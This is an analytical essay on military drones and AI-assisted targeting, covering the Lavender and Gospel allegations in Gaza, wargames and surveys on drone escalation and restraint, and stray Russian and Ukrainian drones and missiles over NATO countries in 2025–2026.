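Most of this comes from leaks. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-July. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

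### Targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, the complaint is that officers approved targets with little checking. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to propose people. According to Vision of Humanity, Lavender at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name and checked only that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

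The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If the officers' account is accurate, their approval added little, because checking that a person is male barely helps distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

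### Could software reduce civilian harm?

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that AI could help protect civilians. Better recognition might reduce mistaken identifications, and designers have built systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the error at Minab, because it can compare far more satellite pictures than people can and search public sources for every address.

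Such a check looks feasible. If software compared all 13,000 targets with public maps and flagged 5 per cent of them, analysts would have 650 cases to examine, or about 17 for each day of the campaign. They could examine the prepared targets before the war began. Even a high rate of false alarms would be acceptable if the check found one school.

But at Minab commanders had a warning and overrode it. A program that blocks a target until an analyst verifies it would be harder to ignore than an alert, though commanders in a hurry could demand a way around that too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, so the Pentagon may lack people to handle what the software flags.

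Civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes, not just the accuracy of each one. Suppose that one strike in 500 hits the wrong place, so that 1,000 strikes cause two such errors. If software halves the error rate but commanders then order 10,000 strikes, they cause ten. The extra strikes could still reduce harm overall if they replace heavier, less precise bombing, but not if commanders would otherwise not have attacked. The Belfer Center paper calls the benefits plausible but gives no measurements of civilian deaths with and without such systems. The claim that software can improve checks is well founded, but the claim that it has reduced harm in war still lacks evidence.

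A mistaken strike can also widen a conflict, because the victims can't see that an old database entry caused it. Iran was already under full-scale attack on 28 February, so it is hard to say whether the deaths at Minab changed what it did next. In a limited exchange, a government that lost a school full of children might well conclude that its enemy had abandoned all restraint. A quick admission could reduce that danger. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the Minab school had been struck. But President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, and more than 120 days later the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

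## Whether drones make leaders readier to use force or better able to hold back

Officers and their software pick targets, but political leaders usually decide whether to attack. Drones affect that decision because they let the attacker strike without putting a crew at risk. Some scholars conclude that leaders will use force more often, while others conclude that crises involving drones are easier to stop.

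### Starting a confrontation and stopping one

A president who sends pilots over hostile territory may later have to explain their deaths or bargain for their release. A drone removes both risks, so the same president may approve a flight or strike that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. That impression can be wrong, since the other side may respond by attacking soldiers or crewed ships.

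The opposing argument is that leaders can more easily hold back after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this "remote-controlled restraint". A leader who has lost only a machine has less practical need to destroy the missile battery that hit it. The loss also causes less anger, and angry people accept more risk to punish an enemy. A government can also ignore a lost drone or deny owning it, which is hard to do when the enemy is holding a captured pilot.

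Two incidents in 2015 allow a rough comparison between the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The two arguments are about different decisions, so both can be right. What matters for the danger overall is their product:

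*E* = *n* × *p*

Suppose two states that use crewed aircraft have 10 confrontations a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of escalating. On average, 0.4 confrontations a year would escalate. If drones cut the chance to 1 per cent but the states now have 30 confrontations a year, the average falls to 0.3. With 60 confrontations, it rises to 0.6. Drones make things worse if they increase the number of confrontations by a larger factor than they reduce the chance of each one escalating. In this invented example, they would have to more than quadruple the number of confrontations.

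### Seven wargames

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested the restraint argument on 28 people with military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, was in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for every team, and each had 30 minutes to draft a response.

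None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later drones and a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The discussions also differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several worried that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed aircraft next, so they looked for a response that would deter Katunia without killing anyone. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily, though even they chose targets that would limit Katunian casualties.

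Seven games are very few, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams with a dead crew is 1 in 35. It is harder to know how far the result applies. The players were American military personnel, not elected leaders who face voters, and they had no live opponent, so the games could not show whether Katunia would have backed down or fired again.

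The games also changed both the type of aircraft and the number of deaths, because four people died in the crewed version. Lin-Greenberg separated these effects in a survey of 158 American officers. Some read that the pilot had been killed, and others that the pilot had been captured or rescued. Officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose harsher responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued. An attack on people seems to count as more serious than an attack on a machine, even if everyone survives.

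He also expects a state to stop holding back if an enemy keeps shooting down its drones, especially if it has few of them. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft, so a country known for showing restraint when its drones are shot down may lose more of them.

### Surveys on sending, shooting and retaliating

In 2016 the Washington think tank CNAS asked 259 Americans, recruited online, about all of these decisions for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. Everyone read about a territorial dispute, but half read a version with drones and half a version with crewed aircraft. The question about retaliation was whether to shoot down the enemy's next military aircraft, with or without a crew.

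| Decision | Approval when the aircraft is a drone | Approval when it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Send it into disputed territory | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the enemy's | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliate after losing one | 23% | 64% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a proposed flight would lead to retaliation. Suppose each approval rate were the chance that a government takes that step, and that both governments think like these respondents. A proposed drone flight would then lead to retaliation 8.6 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23) and a proposed crewed flight 12.1 per cent of the time. At those rates, a 40 per cent rise in the number of proposed flights would cancel the drone's advantage. Approval in an online survey is a poor stand-in for a government's decision, so the exact figures mean little. The narrow margin is more informative, because a country that can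 fly drones over a disputed border every day, without tiring or endangering a pilot, could easily increase its flights by more than that.

Governments have acted largely in line with the table's middle row. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO members usually try to shoot down Russian drones over alliance territory, but nobody fired on three Russian jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025.

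A sample of 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of them with military service, answered questions about retaliation much as the American public did. A sample of 263 Indians was considerably more willing to retaliate for a lost drone, and their willingness to retaliate did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. Across the samples, people who had served in the military were more likely than others to favour retaliation for a drone. Restraint may therefore be weakest in countries with an active border dispute, and among some of the people who advise their leaders.

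*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) casts doubt on the idea that voters push leaders towards drone strikes. McDonald and Walsh found that drones did not raise public support for strikes once they controlled for the choice of target. Someone who reads "drone strike" may picture a terrorist hideout, while someone who reads about bombers may picture a city. If a survey doesn't account for this, support for hitting a particular target can look like support for using drones. CNAS asked about flying into disputed airspace rather than striking anyone, so this result does not contradict its findings. The result does suggest that if drones make leaders readier to strike, it is more because they remove the risk of pilots being killed or captured than because they increase public support.

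### Threats that cost little to carry out

Drones might also prevent fighting if the threat of using them made an adversary back down. Strategists have traditionally doubted this. Thomas Schelling, the leading Cold War theorist of deterrence, argued that a threat is convincing when the side making it gives something up, as when an army burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. If a threat requires no such sacrifice, a government that is bluffing can make it as easily as a government that means it.

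Zegart (2014) argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* that a government that can attack with drones indefinitely, without losing anyone, can plausibly promise to continue. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a war, but the adversary knows that the government's own public may tire of the deaths. In long wars, she argues, the ability to keep going matters more than a dramatic first step. Her later article *Cheap fights, credible threats* draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers and finds that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed.

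According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart was referring to advanced drones that resemble pilotless fighters, used by a state that has them against one that does not. That situation is becoming rarer, since about 100 countries now have access to military drones. For a threat to work, the target also has to believe that the attacks will stop if it complies. In research quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto conclude that armed drones do a poor job of assuring terrorist groups of this, because the same drones keep watching them and can strike at any moment.

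The recent wars support Zegart's claim that drone threats are credible, but not that they make adversaries give in. Ukraine does not doubt that Russia can keep sending drones, yet it has not given in. Iran's warning attacks on Gulf oil sites did not stop Israel from bombing the South Pars gas field. An adversary can believe a threat and still prefer the punishment to surrender, and in that case threats that are cheap to carry out lead to long campaigns.

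### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. It was the third attack on an American drone in two weeks, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down an MQ-9 Reaper on 6 June, and Iran had fired at another Reaper on 13 June and missed.

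President Trump's military advisers settled on strikes against three sites in Iran. *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019) reports that Trump asked about the likely death toll shortly before giving the final order. He was told 150 and cancelled the attack because he thought it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Hours earlier, he had told reporters that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyber attack and more sanctions.

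Iran's choice of target also fits the pattern. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said his men could also have hit an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board, though the type normally has a crew of nine. Janes quotes him as saying that Iran spared the plane because the purpose was to warn. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that an American official confirmed a P-8 had been nearby but placed it in international airspace. If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, the drone gave Iran a way to use force that it thought the United States might tolerate.

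The episode is the best real example of a leader holding back after losing a drone, but it is less reassuring than the wargames. None of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams proposed a strike, while Trump's advisers proposed one that might have killed 150 people, and a president with different instincts could have approved it. Trump held back partly because the drone had no pilot, but he also suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired without orders, and the television host Tucker Carlson had been privately urging him to stay out of a war.

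### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller, and the Americans had to bring it down in the water, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). Russia denied any contact. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the intercept was intentional but that he didn't yet know whether the collision was. Michigan Public's *Despite downed drone, U.S. says it will keep flying near Ukraine* (2023) reports that the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by phone the next day.

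Washington protested, then moved its drone flights farther south "to avoid being too provocative", according to an official quoted in *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision* (Liebermann and Sciutto, 2023). In CNN's *New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering*, an official acknowledged that the drones could see less from the new routes.

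The drone probably made this easier, but President Biden had a strong reason to avoid a clash with a nuclear power whatever kind of aircraft he lost. The incident also endangered the Russian pilot. The American air commander in Europe said the manoeuvre nearly caused both aircraft to crash. If the Su-27 had crashed and killed its pilot, the Russian government would have had a death to respond to, and the absence of an American crew would not have calmed it.

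### The drone that killed at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. Five days later American aircraft, including bombers flown from the United States, hit more than 85 militia and Revolutionary Guard targets in Iraq and Syria with over 125 precision munitions, according to CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East. USIP's *Comments* records that on 7 February a drone strike in Baghdad killed a militia commander whom the Pentagon linked to attacks on Americans.

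Trump said he cancelled a strike in 2019 because of the deaths it was expected to cause. In 2024 American planners went ahead with strikes on targets they had chosen knowing that there would probably be casualties among the people inside, according to General Douglas Sims, director of the Joint Staff (CNN, 2024). SOFX, a military news site, relays a Pentagon figure of about 40 militants killed. The two decisions involved different presidents and adversaries, which limits the comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if leaders respond to the loss of their own people and care little whether the weapon had a pilot.

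The United States still showed some restraint. It held Iran's allies and their Iranian backers responsible but did not bomb Iran itself. Copp, Baldor and Zeyad (2024) describe the first night of strikes, which hit only Iraq and Syria, as the start of a retaliation.

The number of deaths depended partly on chance. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes an army investigation of more than 4,500 pages into failures at the base. A relative of one of the dead soldiers said there had been time to tell the troops to take cover, but poor judgment had prevented it. With a timely warning, the soldiers might have lived and the American response might have been far smaller. The militia that launched the drone could not have known in advance whether the attack would kill soldiers or how strongly the United States would respond.

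### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and struck sites in that country on 7 May. Over the following nights both countries sent drones across the border. India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. On 10 May the two sides attacked each other's air bases with missiles, then agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

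The sequence supports either argument. Drones gave both governments a way to hit back without risking pilots, and without that option they might have turned to missiles sooner. Lin-Greenberg says in his 2025 book that drones add rungs to the escalation ladder, and a leader with an extra rung can choose a smaller step. But extra rungs also make it easier to keep climbing. The drone exchanges satisfied neither side for long, and attacks on air bases came three days after the first strikes. In 2015, Pakistan had shot down an alleged Indian drone over Kashmir and nothing followed, according to CNAS. But that was a single surveillance incident in an ordinary year, while the drones of 2025 arrived during a crisis in which people had already died.

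### Armed drones in large numbers

Lin-Greenberg's wargames and the CNAS survey tested how people respond to losing their own drone, not how they respond when someone else's drone kills their soldiers or citizens. The restraint they found depends on no one having been killed, so there is little reason to expect it from a government that has just lost people. The Tower 22 attack is consistent with this.

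A state that attacks with armed drones may still choose not to retaliate when it loses them. Russia has no cause to avenge a Geran that it never expected to get back. But the next attack is also easier to order, because lost drones cause no grief at home that might persuade a leader to stop. Lin-Greenberg himself warns of this "moral hazard" and says that drones do not prevent war.

Repeated attacks also make a death likely even when each attack is unlikely to cause one. Suppose an armed group attacks foreign bases with drones and each attack has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. Any single attack will probably kill no one, and the country that owns the bases may respond mildly. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent. Mild responses may encourage the group to continue until it kills someone, and the attack that does so may be no larger than the others and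 have the same purpose.

Armed drones therefore probably raise *n*, as in the first argument, but reduce *p* by much less than in the second. How much less depends partly on the defence. If a leader's air defences stop the drones, or the soldiers reach their shelters in time, the leader can treat the attack as a failed one and respond without killing anyone.

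## How stray and untraceable drones create crises with countries outside the war

A country that isn't at war may find a drone over its territory without knowing who launched it, where it was going or whether it is armed. Officers then have minutes to decide whether to shoot it down, and ministers have days to decide how to respond. The government that receives the response must judge whether it is a formality, a warning or preparation for something worse, and a wrong guess at any step carries over into the next.

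### One night over Lithuania

A drone crossed from Belarus at about 1.20 a.m. on 11 November 2026, briefly entered Poland, flew north past the Lithuanian city of Kaunas and left for Latvia. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), which relays the national broadcaster LRT, says that NATO pilots identified the drone near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to destroy it but failed. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) also reports the two failures, along with dozens of sightings of suspected weather balloons from Belarus.

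One missile missed and came down in the northern district of Biržai. Police sent an anti-terrorist unit and forensic experts there, according to Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026). The pilots' caution over Kaunas made sense, because firing at a possibly harmless drone could have dropped a live missile on the city.

By morning officials still didn't know what type of drone it was. One of them thought it might have gone astray during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night. The direction a drone comes from is weak evidence of who sent it. This one came from Belarus, Russia's closest ally, but if the official was right, it belonged to Ukraine, which Lithuania supports.

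Lithuania had about an hour to act because the drone was slow and flew the length of the country. Vilnius, the capital, is about 30 km from Belarus, and a Shahed drone would cover that distance in ten minutes. A cruise missile flying four times as fast would take less than three.

Finding out whose drone it was can take days. LRT (2026) reported in May that the Lithuanian defence minister had needed nearly a week to confirm that an earlier drone, which the radars had missed, was Ukrainian. Opposition parties and journalists usually start asking what the government will do before then.

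### Four causes that can leave the same wreck

A drone may enter a country outside the war because it malfunctioned, someone spoofed its navigation signals, its sender wanted it there, or a state hoped to blame another state for an attack. The wreckage may look much the same in each case.

| Cause | What the sender wanted | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | To hit a target in the war | A single drone off course, with a failed part or a wrong entry in its route |
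| Spoofing by the defender | To hit a target in the war | Several drones displaced together; recordings of false satellite signals |
| Deliberate probing | To enter the outside country | A stored route that leads there |
| False-flag operation | To have someone else take the blame | One state's markings, but another state's launch site or radio link |

The defender here is the country under attack, which is Russia when a Ukrainian drone is flying to a Russian port and Ukraine when a Russian Geran is flying to western Ukraine. Ukrainian spoofing could therefore push a Geran into Poland or Romania without anyone in Moscow having planned it.

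The best evidence of whether somebody sent a drone across a border deliberately is usually the route in its memory. A waypoint in Poland means that somebody chose to send the drone there, while a route that ends in Ukraine suggests that it strayed. But an explosion can destroy the memory, and a drone that an operator steers by live video doesn't need a stored route.

Some cases fit two rows. A Russian spoofer who can shift a Ukrainian drone's apparent position could deliberately send it into Latvia. The drone, the explosive and the launch crew would all be Ukrainian, and only a recording of the false signal would reveal Russia's part. When a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia in May 2026, the Estonian military cited heavy Russian spoofing and jamming, according to Newswav's *Nato jets scrambled after drone flies near Lithuanian capital*. Russia may only have been protecting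 its own territory.

None of the incidents described below is a confirmed false-flag operation, but the materials for one are easy to get. Ukraine has the wreckage of thousands of Gerans and could copy them, as American engineers copied the Shahed. Even genuine markings show only who made a drone, as with the Russian-marked one that Iran probably launched at the United Arab Emirates. Ukraine might gain if NATO entered the war, and Russia might gain if the Baltic states fell out with Ukraine. But the risk of exposure strongly deters Ukraine, because it depends on the governments it would be deceiving.

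An attack disguised as an accident is simpler than a false flag, since the attacker only has to hide its motive. YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) reports that Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, warned parliament in September 2026 that Polish intelligence had found Russian plans to strike countries that support Ukraine and present the strikes as mistakes. YAC News is a small campaigning outlet, but it links to Euronews for the speech. Outsiders can't check the warning, and a government that expects staged accidents will find it harder to recognise a real one.

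### What the counts measure

The most widely quoted count of Russian violations of NATO airspace comes from Frederic Lemieux, who teaches intelligence studies at Georgetown University. *Russia's violation of NATO airspace surged 200% in 2025* (Lemieux, 2026) reports four violations in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Lemieux searched international news coverage, then checked the results against NATO press releases and Institute for the Study of War reports.

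Lemieux calls the 18 violations confirmed, but he included drones that were only strongly suspected to be Russian, such as the five unidentified drones that flew over Île Longue, the base of France's nuclear missile submarines, in December 2025. He counts each incident once, so a single drone crashing in Romania counts as much as the 21 that entered Poland in one night. News editors also pay more attention to drones after a scare, so his count for late 2025 may include some incidents that nobody would have reported in 2022.

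He concludes that Russia is running a deliberate campaign, because the violations have become more frequent, gone deeper and reached more countries. The argument is persuasive for crewed aircraft. Three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes over Estonia in September 2025 with their transponders off, which spoofing does not explain well. But he counts jets and drones together, which can make the drone incursions look deliberate because the jet incursions obviously were.

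Drone incidents would also have increased if Russia had launched more drones and the same share had gone astray. Even if all 18 incidents in 2025 had involved drones, that would be about one for every 3,000 Shahed-type drones Russia launched at Ukraine that year. Ordinary faults and Ukrainian spoofing could plausibly produce that rate.

Separate faults can't plausibly explain the 21 drones that entered Poland in one night. If a raid included 500 drones and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of straying into Poland, the average would be half a drone per raid, and 21 in one night would be practically impossible. The drones must have had a common cause, which could be a Russian decision, a shared error in their routes or Ukrainian spoofing over a wide area. This calculation can't show which.

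Lemieux did not count Ukrainian drones, which make up much of the problem further north. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts drones of any origin that entered Baltic airspace or turned up on the ground. It lists nine incidents in all of 2025 and at least 15 between January and 21 May 2026. At that pace, the full year would bring about 39, more than four times the 2025 total. Of the 24 incidents, 12 were in Latvia, seven in Lithuania and five in Estonia.

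### A friend's drones over the Baltic states

Ukraine has increased its attacks on Russian ports and oil sites around the Baltic Sea, and its drones fly close to NATO's border on the way. In March 2026 one crashed on a frozen lake in Lithuania. The prime minister said the next day that it was Ukrainian and had been heading for Russian oil facilities, according to DW (2026). Others hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant and some empty fuel tanks in Latvia. Jamaica Gleaner's *Europe hit by stray Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that nobody died but that officials' handling of the drones caused a political crisis that brought down the Latvian government.

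On 19 May a Romanian pilot flying from a Lithuanian base shot down a drone over Estonia. LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) describes this as the first time a NATO fighter had shot down a drone in Baltic airspace. Estonia had tracked the drone before it crossed the border, and the defence minister said the decision to shoot it down was based on its course. Ukraine apologised for what it called an "unintended incident", according to The Journal's *Residents of Lithuania's capital told to shelter*.

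The next day, 20 May, another drone appeared near Vilnius. Officials took the president and prime minister to shelters, closed the airspace over the airport and told residents to take cover. Portuguese jets and Lithuanian helicopters searched for the drone, but it disappeared from radar. Bad weather kept the Romanian jets on the ground. A week later, President Gitanas Nausėda said Lithuania would use expensive missiles against intruders if it had to (LRT, *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president*, 2026), although the obstacles on 20 May had been weather and radar coverage.

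Later attempts to shoot down drones had mixed results. French pilots shot one down over Latvia on 8 June, and NATO jets shot down another there in August. On 15 September a NATO jet destroyed a drone near Kaunas. It had probably come from Belarus, though officials had not yet established its origin when The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) was published. Attempts on 11 November failed.

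On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia. The Latvian army sent up an interceptor drone but had not established where the intruder came from when the interceptor returned to its launch site. A few hours later Estonia sounded an alert in six counties, after the governor of Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region reported a Ukrainian attack, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026).

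These episodes show that a country can safely shoot down a drone before it knows who is to blame. Estonia destroyed a drone that belonged to a friendly country, and the result was an apology. Pilots need to know that the object has no crew and that nobody lives where the debris is likely to fall, but they don't need to know who sent it. A government needs to establish that only if it wants to punish someone.

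### Russian weapons over Poland

Poland's incidents have been more serious, because the drones were Russian and the government has increasingly believed that Russia sent them on purpose. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, 21 drones entered Polish airspace and forced airports in Warsaw, Rzeszów and Lublin to close. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, the first time any NATO member is known to have fired shots during the war. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament it was "the closest we have been to ...", but said in the same session that he had no reason to think war was imminent. Both remarks appear in *Poland downs Russian drones in first time a NATO member has fired*, a news report reposted by MCAC, a Maryland state security centre.

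Governments gave conflicting accounts of how the drones came to enter Poland. Moscow denied responsibility. Belarus said that its forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland and had exchanged information with the Polish and Lithuanian militaries. The foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion a deliberate and coordinated strike. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called it reckless whether or not it was deliberate, according to Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

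Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can request when it believes its security is threatened. Estonia did the same after the MiG-31 flight later that month. NATO reportedly decided that the drones did not meet the standard for Article 5, a much bigger step that commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American reactions were divided. The German Marshall Fund's *The Kremlin Again Tests NATO's Frontline* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman who called the incursion an act of war, and a post in which President Trump asked why Russia was violating Polish airspace and ended with "Here we go!"

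The weapons became more dangerous in 2026. On 30 July a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile flew about 100 km into Poland and exploded in a field, leaving a crater 10 metres wide and 5 metres deep. In Notes from Poland's *Russian missile that crashed in Poland carried significant amount of explosive material* (2026), the deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said Poland did not know whether Russia had done this deliberately and would probably find out only through intelligence. A Ukrainian pilot chasing the missile had turned back 20 seconds from the border because he could not enter Polish airspace.

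Romania was having similar trouble and had already shot down drones over its territory. On 12 August the North Atlantic Council, where all member states are represented, met to discuss the violations in both countries, and NATO (2026) expressed full solidarity with them. According to the German aviation site aero.de in *NATO-Staaten verurteilen Luftraumverletzungen durch Russland* (2026) ("NATO states condemn airspace violations by Russia"), the allies also held Russia fully responsible and said the incidents showed it was increasingly willing to take risks. Allies who disagree about Russia's intentions can all sign such a statement, because a country that fires missiles near a border is responsible for where they land, even if it aimed elsewhere.

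Three more weapons came down in Poland on 20 November, during one of the largest Russian attacks of the war. The Polish military had tracked 11 objects that might cross the border, put Patriot batteries on alert and sent up fighters, but the three that crossed all reached the ground. Nobody was hurt. *Rockets and a drone. Several Russian objects entered Poland* (Jagnieża, 2026) and *Russian missiles crash inside Poland* (Cole, 2026) both list a Kh-101, another missile and what was most likely a jet-powered drone. By 1 December, an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) counted three missiles. If the later count is correct, Polish officials at first mistook a cruise missile for a drone even though they had the wreckage.

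Tusk called the strikes "an intentional provocation", according to The Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026). His main evidence was that the missiles fell while European troops were holding an exercise about 35 km away to prepare for a possible postwar mission to Ukraine. The timing is suggestive, but the exercise had already lasted 11 days, and Russia often attacks western Ukraine. A stored flight route would be much stronger evidence of intent. A day before the strikes, Fox News had quoted Trump as saying that earlier drones and missiles had landed in Poland "by mistake", so the leaders of two allied countries were working from opposite assumptions about Russia's intent.

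### Restraint, or few deaths

None of these incidents has led to fighting between NATO and Russia. There have been more than 50, counting Lemieux's 33 violations, the 15 Baltic incidents of early 2026 and the later ones described above. This record is only limited evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if each of 50 incidents had a 2 per cent chance of starting a fight, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them did. Many of the incidents also involved Ukrainian drones, which gave NATO little reason to fight Russia.

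Some of the restraint seems robust. Russia did not retaliate when NATO aircraft shot down its drones in September 2025, which fits the experiments in which people who had lost only a machine showed restraint. NATO can respond in many ways short of war, from issuing a statement to holding Article 4 talks to sending extra aircraft. Its members must also agree unanimously before it acts, so one impatient government can't commit the alliance to a war.

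The best test came in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in a Polish village during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine. For several hours many people suspected Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2022) recounts that American officials then said Ukrainian forces had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. NATO governments waited for the evidence. If they had acted on the first reports, they would have punished Russia for a missile that Ukraine had fired.

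But two deaths and a few hours are a mild test. The missile of July 2026 carried a large warhead over 100 km of inhabited country, and nobody has suggested that Russia made sure it landed in a field. If it had hit an apartment block, investigators could have traced it to Russia within hours and still not known whether Russia had meant to hit Poland. The American response to the deaths at Tower 22 suggests that the Polish government would then have been under great pressure to use force. NATO's restraint after attacks on empty ground is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack like that.

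Even then, a war with Russia would not follow automatically. After the July missile, Tusk said that Poland would consider giving Ukraine more help, including Patriot systems. A deadlier incident would probably lead first to more help of this kind, so stray weapons may gradually draw NATO into the existing war before they start a separate one. A nuclear exchange would require several further decisions by leaders who know the risks.

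### Better attribution or a firmer answer

Olga Oliker of the International Crisis Group and Alexander Graef of the European Leadership Network think the greatest danger is misinterpretation. In Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem*, they argue that governments can mistake routine military friction for a deliberate signal, a signal for escalation, or a civilian's drone for one sent by a hostile state. Heavy media attention then pushes leaders to act before they know what happened.

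Oliker and Graef recommend that governments improve their radar and analysis to tell these cases apart, and respond in proportion to each. They say allies should agree on when their forces may fire and settle in advance whether police, soldiers or private operators deal with a drone over an airport. They also want governments to keep military communication channels open, even limited ones. These measures are sensible, but most of them help with identification rather than with working out intent. Better radar would have helped Lithuania find its missing drones, but Poland would still not have known from it why a Kh-101 turned west.

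Supporters of a firmer response argue that if Russia can always claim an accident, waiting for proof of intent may delay action indefinitely while the incursions continue. Lemieux argues that Russia can use the incursions to learn how soon NATO detects an intruder and how it responds, at little risk, because each one stays below the level of an armed attack. NATO's condemnation in August did not prevent the strikes in November, but no threat could have deterred them if they were accidents.

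Radek Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, has proposed shooting down missiles and drones that approach Poland while they are still over Ukraine. He argues that this would be self-defence if Ukraine requested it, and says that Ukraine has. Firing 50 km before the border would gain about four minutes against a cruise missile and 16 against a Shahed. It would also close the gap in defences that let the missile of 30 July through when the Ukrainian pilot turned back.

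Most of the weapons that approach Poland never enter it. Of the 11 objects that the Polish military tracked on 20 November, eight stayed out of Poland. On 30 July about 20 missiles were at one point heading towards Poland, and one crossed the border. An air-defence battery that fired at everything on such a course would mostly shoot down weapons aimed at Ukraine. Ukrainians would welcome that, but Russia could reasonably conclude that NATO had joined Ukraine's air defence. An interceptor that hit a Ukrainian jet or fell on a village would also create a new crisis. Sikorski himself is cautious about the damage such interceptions might cause.

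On 1 December Rutte said there was "no consensus" among the allies on the idea. NATO had sent a surveillance plane after the November strikes, and its top commander was considering what else to deploy. More interceptors and radars inside Poland would be a firmer response, and they would stop a missile whether it strayed or was fired at Poland deliberately. They would also make it less likely that the next missile kills enough people to force a decision.

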